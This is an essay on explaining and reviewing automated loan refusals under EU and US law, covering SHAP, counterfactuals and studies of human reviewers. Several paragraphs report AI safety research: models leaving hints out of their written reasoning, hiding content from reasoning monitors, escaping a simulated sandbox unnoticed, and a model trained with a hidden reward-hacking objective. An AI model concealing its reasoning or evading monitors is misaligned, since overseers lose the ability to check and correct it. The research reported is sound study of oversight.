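The amendment does not postpone Article 86, the right to an explanation, which still takes effect on 2 August 2026. The right may be of little use at first, though, because it applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendment postpones the rules that define them. The exemption for older systems also covers the whole Act, apart from its bans on certain uses. On a plain reading, most refused applicants would have little to rely on before December 2027, though a court might read the Act more generously.

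### The human who signs

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people only against fully automated decisions, so a lender could try to avoid it by having an officer approve each refusal. If that approval counts as human involvement, the applicant loses the right to contest the decision with a human and the guaranteed explanation of its logic under Article 15, which refers to the same kind of decision. The cheapest way to comply would then be to pay somebody to click "confirm", which would add to the lender's wage bill without helping the applicant.

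Europe's data protection authorities wrote in guidelines finalised in 2018 that a company can't escape Article 22 by inventing human involvement, and that someone who routinely applies a machine's result without influencing it does not count as human involvement. The Court of Justice later dealt with a more complicated arrangement, in which one company ran the model and the person involved worked for another.

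In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the EU, a person who had been refused a loan asked the credit agency SCHUFA to explain their score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and it argued that the bank had made the decision. The court reasoned that, on this argument, the applicant could not get a full explanation from either company, because the bank couldn't explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA would not have to. It held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, which the GDPR prohibits in principle, if the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes the finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", which means the bank's staff rarely changed the result.

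How often reviewers depart from the score is good evidence of whether they are really reviewing decisions, but it can mislead. The invented lender's reviewers did real work and overturned 39,500 of 1,000,000 decisions, which means they agreed with the model 96% of the time. A reviewer who accepted every decision unread would agree 100% of the time. These two figures will always be close if the model is usually right, so a court also has to ask what the reviewer read and whether they had the power to disagree.

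Newer laws try to define automated decisions by whether a human was meaningfully involved. In the UK, a decision counts as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A* page reproduces one part of the test: anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. California's privacy rules on automated decisions are more concrete, and do not apply if a human knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Nominal human involvement would not meet that test. If the involvement does meet it, the rules do not cover the business, and the customer has no right under them to find out whether the human reviewed the decision properly.

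Colorado has no general exemption for decisions that a person makes after considering a model's output. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers any model whose output is more than a trivial factor in an important decision and affects its outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending. It exempts software that only summarises or organises information for a human. If a loan officer refuses a loan partly because of a model's score, the law applies however carefully the officer considered the decision.

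Within 30 days of a refusal, the lender must describe the decision and the model's role in it in plain language. The applicant can then ask for the model's name and developer and for the types and sources of the personal data it used. That would have helped the SCHUFA customer who could not find out where the date of an address came from. The applicant can also have wrong data corrected, though not a score or a prediction, and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision.

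The law also defines that review more fully than the GDPR does. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, must not default to the model's output, and must know the principal factors behind it. A lender that uses a neural network would probably need post-hoc explanations to identify those factors. Developers must supply instructions for these reviews where they apply.

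But the lender owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the statute doesn't define the phrase. The invented lender would have had to spend €600 to rescue a loan worth €300 to it. If a review is commercially reasonable only when it pays for itself, Colorado's law doesn't require one in the cases that lenders already neglect. If the phrase means that a business of that size can afford the review, the applicant gets one. The attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the right by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect.

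Enforcement is also modest. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and a refused applicant can't sue under the new law. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the state's law department would need two-fifths of one extra employee. The AI company xAI was already challenging Colorado's AI legislation in court, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the case could delay the new law's start.

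The GDPR gives a firm right to human intervention, but only to people refused by a machine alone, whereas Colorado covers nearly everyone whom a model helped to refuse but lets cost limit what they get. The EU rule could still change, since the European Commission has proposed rewording Article 22 to make solely automated decisions easier to justify under a contract. An early Council draft dropped that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi. Member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

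### A person for every decision

None of the laws compared here requires hand audits of all automated decisions. A few require a person to be involved in every decision of a particular kind, usually where a mistake could do serious harm.

The EU's AI Act requires manual checks for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera. Article 14 forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. National or EU law can waive the second check for police, border and asylum authorities, who are among the most likely users, if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Article 26 also bars the police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match from a system that searches recorded footage.

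American states have set their strictest requirements for health insurers. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids an insurer's software to deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Only a physician or another competent clinician may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation. An Arizona law in force since July 2026 requires a medical director to review such denials individually and use independent judgment.

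These duties apply only to denials. Software may help an insurer approve a treatment quickly, but a clinician must take responsibility for a denial. A similar lending law would let the invented lender keep approving loans automatically but require a loan officer to review every refusal, including the one over the renamed street. It would do nothing about wrong approvals, which the lender already has a reason to look for. The insurance laws also depend on a qualified person being able to judge the case without the model. Doctors decided what was medically necessary long before insurers used software, so a doctor can decide from the patient's file without knowing how the program reached its conclusion.

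From 1 July 2027, California's SB 947 bars employers from using an output that a human cannot corroborate. Corroborating an output means finding other evidence for it. A manager whose software flags an employee for missing shifts can check the rota and the door records without understanding the software. Taken literally, the rule requires somebody to check each output before the employer relies on it, which comes close to a hand audit of every decision that counts. Predictions would be the hardest to corroborate. If a model estimates that a worker is likely to resign next year, there may be no record to confirm it, and the employer would have to do without the estimate even if the model were usually right.

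## Can a person follow how a complex model reached its decision?

Colorado will soon require anyone who reconsiders a refusal to know the principal factors behind the model's output, and the EU's Court of Justice expects a lender to explain how it used the applicant's data. Both are easy with a points table. With a neural network like Nubank's, engineers need a separate method to find the factors. They mostly divide the score among the inputs, look for a change in the inputs that would reverse the decision, read the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, or trace what happens inside the network. Only tracing examines the calculation itself, and it takes by far the most skilled work.

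### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for a score. A popular tool for this, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory that was meant for dividing revenue among partners. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, set it out for an input *i* among *n* inputs:

φ(i) = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

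Here S is any group of the other inputs, |S| is the size of that group, and f(S) is the model's average output given only the inputs in S. The formula gives the average change in output when *i* is added, across every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

In a simpler version of the invented example, the lender assessing the woman with the renamed street uses a neural network with only two inputs, her time at her current address and her number of recent enquiries. The network still gives her 671, against a threshold of 700. To leave out an input, the software replaces it with values from other applicants' files and averages the resulting scores.

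| Inputs the network has for her | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 731 |
| Four enquiries | 721 |
| Four months at the address | 691 |
| Both | 671 |

If the address goes in first, the score falls from 731 to 691, a loss of 40. If it goes in after the enquiries, the score falls from 721 to 671, a loss of 50. The average loss is 45, so the address gets a share of −45. The enquiries lower the score by 10 points if they go in first and 20 if they go in second, so they get a share of −15. The shares add up to −60, the difference between her score of 671 and the average of 731.

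A letter with these numbers would direct the applicant to the error in her address entry, but somebody would have to run the network again with the correct 21 years to find her proper score. She wouldn't necessarily score 716, because the −45 compares four months with other applicants' entries, not with 21 years.

Two inputs make four combinations, and SCHUFA's twelve criteria would make 4,096. The number doubles with each further input, so for most complex models the software estimates each input's share from a sample of combinations. Another tool, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, has the model score them all, fits a simple linear formula to the scores, and gives the formula's weights as the explanation.

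Both tools feed the model data about people who may not exist, such as a 20-year-old who has had a bank contract for 22 years. A dishonest lender can exploit this by building a model that recognises made-up applicants and treats them fairly while discriminating against real ones. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of such tricks, describes an experiment in which SHAP and LIME consistently produced fair-looking explanations for a model that discriminated.

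### One refusal, several reasons

Honest lenders get conflicting explanations too. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model from four sets of decision trees and a neural network, using a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. Two explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, agreed on eight of the model's ten most important inputs but ranked them differently. Owning a home outright ranked first with LIME and eleventh with SHAP.

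Pratama and Tseng also found that income pushed applicants' predicted risk in the same direction in only 53% of the cases they examined, which they compare to a coin flip. This is weak evidence of unreliability, because a model that consistently treated high income as good would also produce a roughly even split, lowering the risk for well-paid applicants and raising it for the rest.

*XALIGN* (2026) compares the explanation tools LIME and SHAP (in two versions) on German credit data. They showed similar patterns for loan length, loan amount and the state of the applicant's current account, but disagreed on the size or even the direction of some inputs' effects. A lender has to choose one of these explanations for its letter to the applicant. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of practitioners said they ran into such conflicts in their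 daily work. In 86% of responses to an online survey, practitioners either settled the conflict by an arbitrary rule, such as using their favourite tool, or didn't know how to settle it.

Preparing the data differently can change the explanation of a decision even when the model stays the same. Hwang and colleagues used SHAP to explain a prediction about one person's income, based on American census data, and age ranked as the most important input. When they grouped ages into twelve equal bands, age dropped to fifth. In a similar experiment, merging White people with either Black or Asian people into one category reduced the reported importance of race to almost nothing. A lender who feared a discrimination claim could try several groupings, each a normal way to prepare data, and keep the one that looked best.

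The explanation also depends on the choice of model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five models on each of 24 datasets, four based on decision trees and one a linear formula, and looked only at cases where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons between two models, SHAP ranked the inputs substantially differently, and in 76.8% at least one of the top three inputs differed. For some defendants in the COMPAS data, two models both predicted a high risk of reoffending, but SHAP attributed the largest share of one model's prediction to earlier convictions (38%) and the largest share of the other's to age (42%).

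The explanations could still be right, because two models can reach the same answer by different routes, and a refused applicant is entitled to the reasons of the model that refused her. The result is better evidence against treating a reason as a fact about the applicant, since a lender that replaces its model next year may give the same person different advice. Thackshanaramana suggests checking each explanation against several alternative models and sending cases with poor agreement to a human. When four models agreed closely on the reasons for a case, a fifth agreed 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when they didn't. This is a sensible way to pick files for review, but the lender would have to keep several models, and all of them could rely on the mistaken address.

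An applicant doesn't want a list of numbers showing how much each factor raised or lowered the risk, so lenders are tempted to have a language model turn the list into a letter. Pratama and Tseng tried this with a small language model and checked its letter about a 34-year-old who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model put the risk of default at 94%. The letter attributed this to the applicant's age, income, venture plans and housing. According to the researchers' attributions, age, income and the venture all lowered the risk. The letter omitted the size of the loan, which raised the risk most.

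Pratama and Tseng audited only one letter, which is too few to estimate an error rate, and a larger language model might have done better. But the letter was fluent and would have passed a casual reading. They recommend using software to compare every factor in the letter, and the direction of its effect, with the attributions before the letter goes out, and sending a standard template if they don't match. This check can't detect cases where the attributions themselves are wrong about how the model reached its decision.

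### What would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "with €4,000 more income you would have been accepted". The Court of Justice suggested something close to this for credit scores. Software can find such a change without anyone knowing how the network works.

But many such statements are usually true at once. On the SCHUFA table, the invented applicant is 29 points short. If nothing else in her record changed, she would have 765 points with 21 years at her address, up to 770 with no enquiries from outside banking, and up to 726 with a mortgage. The lender could truthfully send her any of these explanations. If it picks the enquiries, she will stop shopping around for loans for a year and won't learn about the wrong address.

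Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, describe how a lender could hide discrimination by choosing which true explanation to give. In one made-up example, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 applies for a loan. The smallest change that gets her accepted, counted by the number of inputs altered, is €3,000 more income and being a man. To avoid saying that, the lender tells her that she would have been accepted with €1,000 more income, a permanent job and another year of age, which is also true. If an auditor asks why it chose an explanation with three changes, the lender says that it prefers the *closest* alternative, measured by distance on rescaled data, and its explanation does come first by that measure.

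They then tested whether an auditor could catch this on real census data, with a lender that concealed every explanation involving sex, marital status or family relationship. The auditor had the lender's code. When the lender claimed to choose the closest alternative, the auditor could recompute the options and see that the claim was false. When it claimed to choose the alternative with the fewest changes, its explanations for the first ten people were all consistent with that claim. The auditor had to check 100 people to find eight whose explanations weren't. An auditor who has only the letters has almost no chance of catching the lender.

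Random variation also makes it harder for an auditor to detect that a search avoided sensitive inputs. The search tool that Hinns and colleagues used starts from random changes, so its results vary from run to run. In 25 of 100 paired runs, the search that avoided sensitive inputs found explanations with fewer changes, on average, than the search that could use every input. An auditor looking for a drop in quality as evidence would often see an improvement instead.

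*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) concludes from this kind of ambiguity that explanations produced after the fact can't serve the purposes of the law, because the giver and the receiver usually have opposing interests. I don't think that applies to every counterfactual. The argument works against a lender who chooses which question to answer, but it is much weaker when the applicant or a regulator chooses. If a regulator asks what the woman would have scored as a man, there is one correct answer, and the lender must either run the model and report it or lie.

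Some models also react sharply to small changes in their inputs. Pratama and Tseng found that changing the inputs by 1% moved their model's predicted risk by nearly 8 percentage points on average. With such a model, the smallest change that would reverse a refusal may be too small to mean anything to the person refused.

### Do explanations help people find the mistake?

Even if the explanation is accurate, a reviewer has to use it to notice when the decision is wrong, and experiments testing this ability have given mostly disappointing results.

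*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, who each read 25 brain scans, among the most reliable in its field. The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the image areas that had influenced the AI. The gain from adding the map was too small to distinguish from chance. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians who got explanations as well as predictions became more confident, but their reliance on the AI and their reported trust in it did not change significantly.

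Most of the machine's decisions are right, so average accuracy can hide whether people catch its mistakes, which is what matters for an audit. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports results separately for right and wrong AI suggestions. Participants first gave their own answer and then saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation. When the two answers differed and the explanation was in text, people with no experience of AI switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time if it was right and 73.3% of the time if it was wrong. The explanations persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad. People with experience of AI did better, switching 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

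Explanations have had mixed effects in studies. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports three studies. In one, explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. In another comparison, people who saw explanations agreed most with correct predictions and recovered most often from wrong ones. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, lay people who read radiology reports made more accurate judgements when they had an explanation. Explanations probably help most when the reader can check them against something. A written reason about a radiology report refers to words on the page, while a coloured patch on a brain scan shows where the network was sensitive but not why.

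### Reasoning written out in words

A lender that uses a language model can ask for its chain of thought, a few paragraphs of reasoning about the applicant's file that end in a decision. This may be the easiest explanation to follow, but it can leave out information the model used. In a 2025 test, Anthropic's researchers added hints to exam-style questions, some pointing to the right answer and some to a wrong one, and picked out the cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. In the rest, an auditor would have read a plausible argument that left out the real cause. In the same way, an applicant's surname might affect a credit decision without appearing in the explanation.

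A model's written reasoning may be trustworthy, at least on some tasks. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), who came from rival AI companies and outside groups, argued that models which reason in human language offer a chance to catch misbehaviour by reading what they write. A language model does only a limited amount of calculation for each fragment of text it produces, so on a hard enough task it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, and a monitor can read them too. The argument covers only tasks too hard to do without writing. The researchers also called the opportunity fragile and asked developers to consider how their training choices would affect it.

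The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied how their monitorability is changing. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. On 2 December 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* with a technical paper. In that paper, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

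*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best of the earlier models that AISI tested could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

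*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra, without writing out its reasoning, can do tasks that take a person probably 15 to 40 minutes and get them right half the time. The same researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. Scores also rose quickly on OpenAI's tests of how well a model can reshape its reasoning on instruction. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a study in which 13 models managed this in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports a later test in which Astra scored 60.9% for reasoning of moderate length, against 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

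Some of the tests are far removed from loan decisions. In one, AISI had agents try to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which it refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI still thinks monitoring is useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reading a model's reasoning catches far more than reading only its actions and outputs.

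The 40 minutes matter more to a refused applicant than the escapes do, because a lender's model has no obvious motive to deceive the loan officer. But a decision about a €10,000 loan is probably less than a 40-minute problem, so a model like Astra could settle it before writing anything. Its written explanation might then only justify the decision after the fact, or it might be accurate. An auditor can test this with a counterfactual, changing an input such as the surname and seeing whether the decision changes while the stated reasons stay the same.

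### Tracing the network itself

The remaining method is to examine the network itself and work out which parts produced the answer. Looking at one artificial neuron at a time mostly fails because each neuron represents many concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network to separate the activity of the first into *features*, patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as a city or a tone of voice. The policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, in a sceptical essay about explaining neural networks, acknowledges that this worked surprisingly well and that researchers had found tens of millions of features in language models.

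In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers used such features to diagram how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered particular prompts. Their method takes one prompt and the network's internal activity and produces a graph of features, with arrows showing how they influence one another. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that the graph had captured a real step.

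The same method showed why a model's explanation of its own reasoning can't replace a trace of its computation. When Claude added 36 and 59, one path in the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

The researchers reported that it took a person a few hours to understand a graph, even for prompts of only tens of words. They also reported that the graphs captured only a fraction of the calculation and gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A credit file is much longer than those prompts. If each decision took three hours to trace, tracing just the 137 wrong decisions that the invented lender makes on an average day would take 411 hours, and the lender would first have to identify them.

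Automation has since taken over part of this work. Within months Anthropic released software that draws the graphs for models whose weights are public, so people now spend most of their time reading the graphs, naming the features and testing whether their explanation holds. AI agents can attempt some of that too, and the figures from 2025 are likely to be out of date. I found no published figure I could rely on for the time per loan decision.

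Expert teams have also audited a whole model, rather than a single decision, to look for a hidden objective. In the experiment that Amodei described, Anthropic trained a model to get high scores from the software that had graded it during training by exploiting that software's quirks, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams who didn't know this investigated the model over several days. Three found the objective, using the training data, the model's behaviour and its internal features. The fourth, which could send the model messages but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. Later in 2025 Anthropic gave the same task to an AI agent, which succeeded in 13% of attempts, or 42% when a second layer of software pooled the findings of many parallel runs.

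That experiment had one planted fault, and the teams knew there was something to look for. Still, it shows how tracing a model's internal features could help people audit credit decisions. Suppose a network has learned to guess an applicant's ethnic origin from her address and enquiries. Attribution would list the address and the enquiries, and a counterfactual would identify one of them. Only someone looking at the internal features might find that the network was guessing her ethnic origin.

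### How much explanation a refused applicant needs

Hyperdimensional doubts that neural networks will ever be explainable in a way that satisfies human reason. Training searches an enormous space for whatever works, and nothing in that search favours solutions that people can follow. The essay relies on the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that for some systems, even complete information gives no quicker way to predict the result than running the whole process. It also quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, who thinks that a large share of a network's features may be so rare that researchers can't recover them. It concludes that "regulations that expect perfect explainability from neural networks are unlikely to age well."

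The conclusion seems right, but it is narrower than it may appear. Irreducibility rules out a short general account of what a network will do, but it doesn't prevent people from rerunning the network with one entry changed, which takes a fraction of a second of computing rather than hours of expert work. Most of what the applicant needs to know can be found this way, including which entries the network used and how correcting one would change the score.

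*AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* argues that clinicians don't need to follow each computational step, but do need clear, well-grounded reasons that fit accepted medical reasoning. It says AI should meet the standard expected of human reasoning, not "an unattainable level of mathematical clarity". A loan officer can't describe what happened in their brain either. But a bank can test an officer's reasons by questioning the officer and asking a colleague, whereas a language model's letter can get three factors backwards and still sound as if an officer wrote it.

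Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, takes the opposite view from the doctors. He argues that a post-hoc explanation is only an approximation with no guarantee of accuracy, so it can't reliably reveal an unfair decision or support an appeal. He would limit fully automated decisions to interpretable models and would not automate any predictions about what people will do, including whether loan applicants will default.

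Whether partial explanations are enough depends on what the applicant wants to contest. To show that an entry is wrong, she needs the list of entries and a rerun of the model, however complex the model is. To show that a correct entry deserved less weight, she needs a system audit. If she wants to show that the lender discriminated, the lender can choose which true explanation to give her, so the doubts raised by Douglas and by Hinns and colleagues apply most strongly here. A points table would show whether the model used her sex directly.

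It is uncertain how much accuracy lenders would lose if they had to use simple models. In Pratama and Tseng's test on 6,517 applications, their complex model would have turned away 40 of the 5,095 people who repaid. A standard linear formula, which a person could work through, would have turned away 570 of them and accepted more of the people who defaulted. That formula was only a baseline, so the gap probably overstates the loss. But if even a small part of the gap remained with a better simple model, requiring one would give every refused applicant a perfectly clear reason while also causing more applicants to be refused.

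## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

A loan officer who knows exactly why a model refused somebody still has to judge whether the refusal was right, and officers make mistakes too. Review lowers the number of errors only if people repair more wrong decisions than they spoil right ones. Let *p* be the share of the model's decisions that are wrong, *c* the reviewers' catch rate and *f* their false correction rate. The share of decisions that are wrong after review is:

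p − pc + (1 − p)f

The term pc is the share of decisions that reviewers correct, and (1 − p)f is the share that were right but that reviewers overturn. When the invented lender's reviewers caught 60% of errors and overturned 1% of right decisions, they cut wrong decisions from 50,000 to 29,500. If the lender hires hastier reviewers, with c = 40% and f = 4%, they correct 20,000 errors but add 38,000. The lender then pays for a million reviews and ends the year with 68,000 wrong decisions, up from 50,000 without review.

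If reviewers catch 40% of the model's errors, review fixes as many errors as it adds when reviewers wrongly overturn a share f = pc ÷ (1 − p) of the model's correct decisions, where p is the model's error rate and c is the catch rate. For this lender, that share is about 2.1%. The limit falls as the model improves, because reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake.

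| Model's error rate | False correction rate at which review breaks even, if reviewers catch 40% of errors |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.4% |

If the model is wrong only 1% of the time, reviewers who spoil one right decision in 200 do more harm than good.

For yes-or-no decisions, there is a simpler test that doesn't require *p*. Review reduces errors if more than half of the reviewers' changes are right. The hasty reviewers made 58,000 changes, about a third of which were right. Both tests count a wrong refusal and a wrong approval as equally bad. Someone who thinks wrong refusals do more harm might accept a review that adds errors overall, if most of the new errors are wrong approvals.

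### What the policies assume

Laws that rely on human review assume that *c* is high and *f* is low. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 laws, bills, guidelines, manuals and court rulings from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that an official keeps discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight the policies call for. People follow bad advice and reject good advice, and seeing an explanation often makes them trust the machine more, even when it is wrong.

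Green also thinks the policies have confused goals. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so it is useless if it isn't allowed to change any.

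Green's article reviews the literature without pooling the results, and much of that literature tested lay people on simulated cases. Some studies find automation bias, which keeps *c* low, while others find that people overrule the machine too often, which makes *f* high.

### Following too much and too little

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, gave 554 online participants short profiles of real American defendants whom courts had released before trial. Each participant estimated, for 25 defendants, the chance that the person would miss a court date or be arrested again. The researchers already knew the outcomes. A randomly chosen group also saw a prediction from a statistical model built from past cases.

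Participants who did not see the model's prediction wrongly labelled 17.7% of the harmless defendants as likely to offend or abscond. Those who saw it wrongly labelled 14.8%, and the model alone 10.1%. Seeing the prediction helped participants make fewer of these errors, but they still made more than the model alone. Whether this counts for or against human review depends on the alternative. A court choosing between a judge working alone and a judge with a score might want the score. But a law that adds a reviewer to a working model should be judged against the model alone, and by that standard the participants increased the error rate.

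The more confident participants were, the worse they did, and their ratings of the model's accuracy were also unrelated to its actual accuracy on the cases they saw. Their risk estimates were higher than the model's in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. The gap came from participants' reactions to earlier arrests and convictions, not to race itself. Black defendants had more of these on average, and the model had already counted them. A loan officer could make the same mistake by marking an applicant down for four recent credit enquiries that her score already reflected.

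Professionals did no better in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a small loan to pay back, then trained models to predict who did well. Next, 1,411 people who worked in recruitment or banking chose one of these "applicants" from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if their choices had performed well. Some chose alone, while others had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a generic one that used both and favoured men and Germans.

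The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic, discriminatory one, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate. The generic model shifted their choices against women and Italians. But they paid little attention to either model. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but those with a model earned no more than those without one.

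Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. But a reviewer can show both at once, as these professionals did when they overrode good advice to suit their own preferences and also absorbed some of the model's prejudice. The stakes were small, and adding sums is quite different from doing a job, so the exact rates may not apply to a bank.

Few experiments measure both *c* and *f*. The 2025 experiment on text explanations comes close. In it, people with no experience of AI rejected bad advice barely more often than good advice. Its figures cover only disagreements, so they can't be used directly in the formula, but reviewers who behave like that will make decisions worse if the machine is usually right.

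Scores can also change reviewers' goals. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) found with 2,140 lay participants that seeing a risk score made people weigh risk more heavily. In a simulation of government aid, this cut the aid by 8.3%. An officer who sees a default score first may become stricter about every file, including those the model scored correctly.

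*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the widest survey of such experiments, covering 370 results from 106 studies. It found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, but where the AI was better, adding a person usually made things worse. The second case applies to a lender that adopts a model because it outperforms its loan officers.

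*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that many of these experiments gave people little chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable, and so may understate what practised reviewers can do. That is plausible for a bank officer who works with the same model for years. But the officer needs to find out which overrides were right, and a lender never sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

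### Judges who overrule the score

Judges have more authority and experience than many laboratory participants, and they use their discretion freely. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, reports an experiment in which judges followed the recommendations of a common pretrial tool 70% of the time. Kentucky has required judges to consult a risk tool since 2011. According to Green and Chen, the tool recommended immediate release without money bail for 90% of defendants, but the share whom judges released on those terms rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back.

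*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the best evidence on the quality of judges' overrides, using cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The researchers faced the same problem as the invented lender, since nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved on release. Because the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, lenient judges released people much like those whom strict judges detained, and the researchers used the lenient judges' cases to estimate the missing outcomes. They then compared each judge with the algorithm, set to release the same share of defendants, so that leniency alone wouldn't make a judge look less accurate.

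The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm and one in ten did better. Nearly seven in ten did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. The study covered only 62 judges, as *Man and machine* notes, so the share who beat the algorithm is uncertain.

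Weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. After hearing a case in which a defendant had committed a serious violent crime while on release, they became stricter with everyone for a while, including people at low risk. Such judges often overrule the machine, so a regulator who used the override rate to check whether review was real would rate them highly.

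### Seconds per case

Human review can also become a formality in practice. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but the digital rights group Panoptykon found that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. It blamed lack of time, fear of supervisors and faith in the computer's objectivity. Poland dropped the system in 2019.

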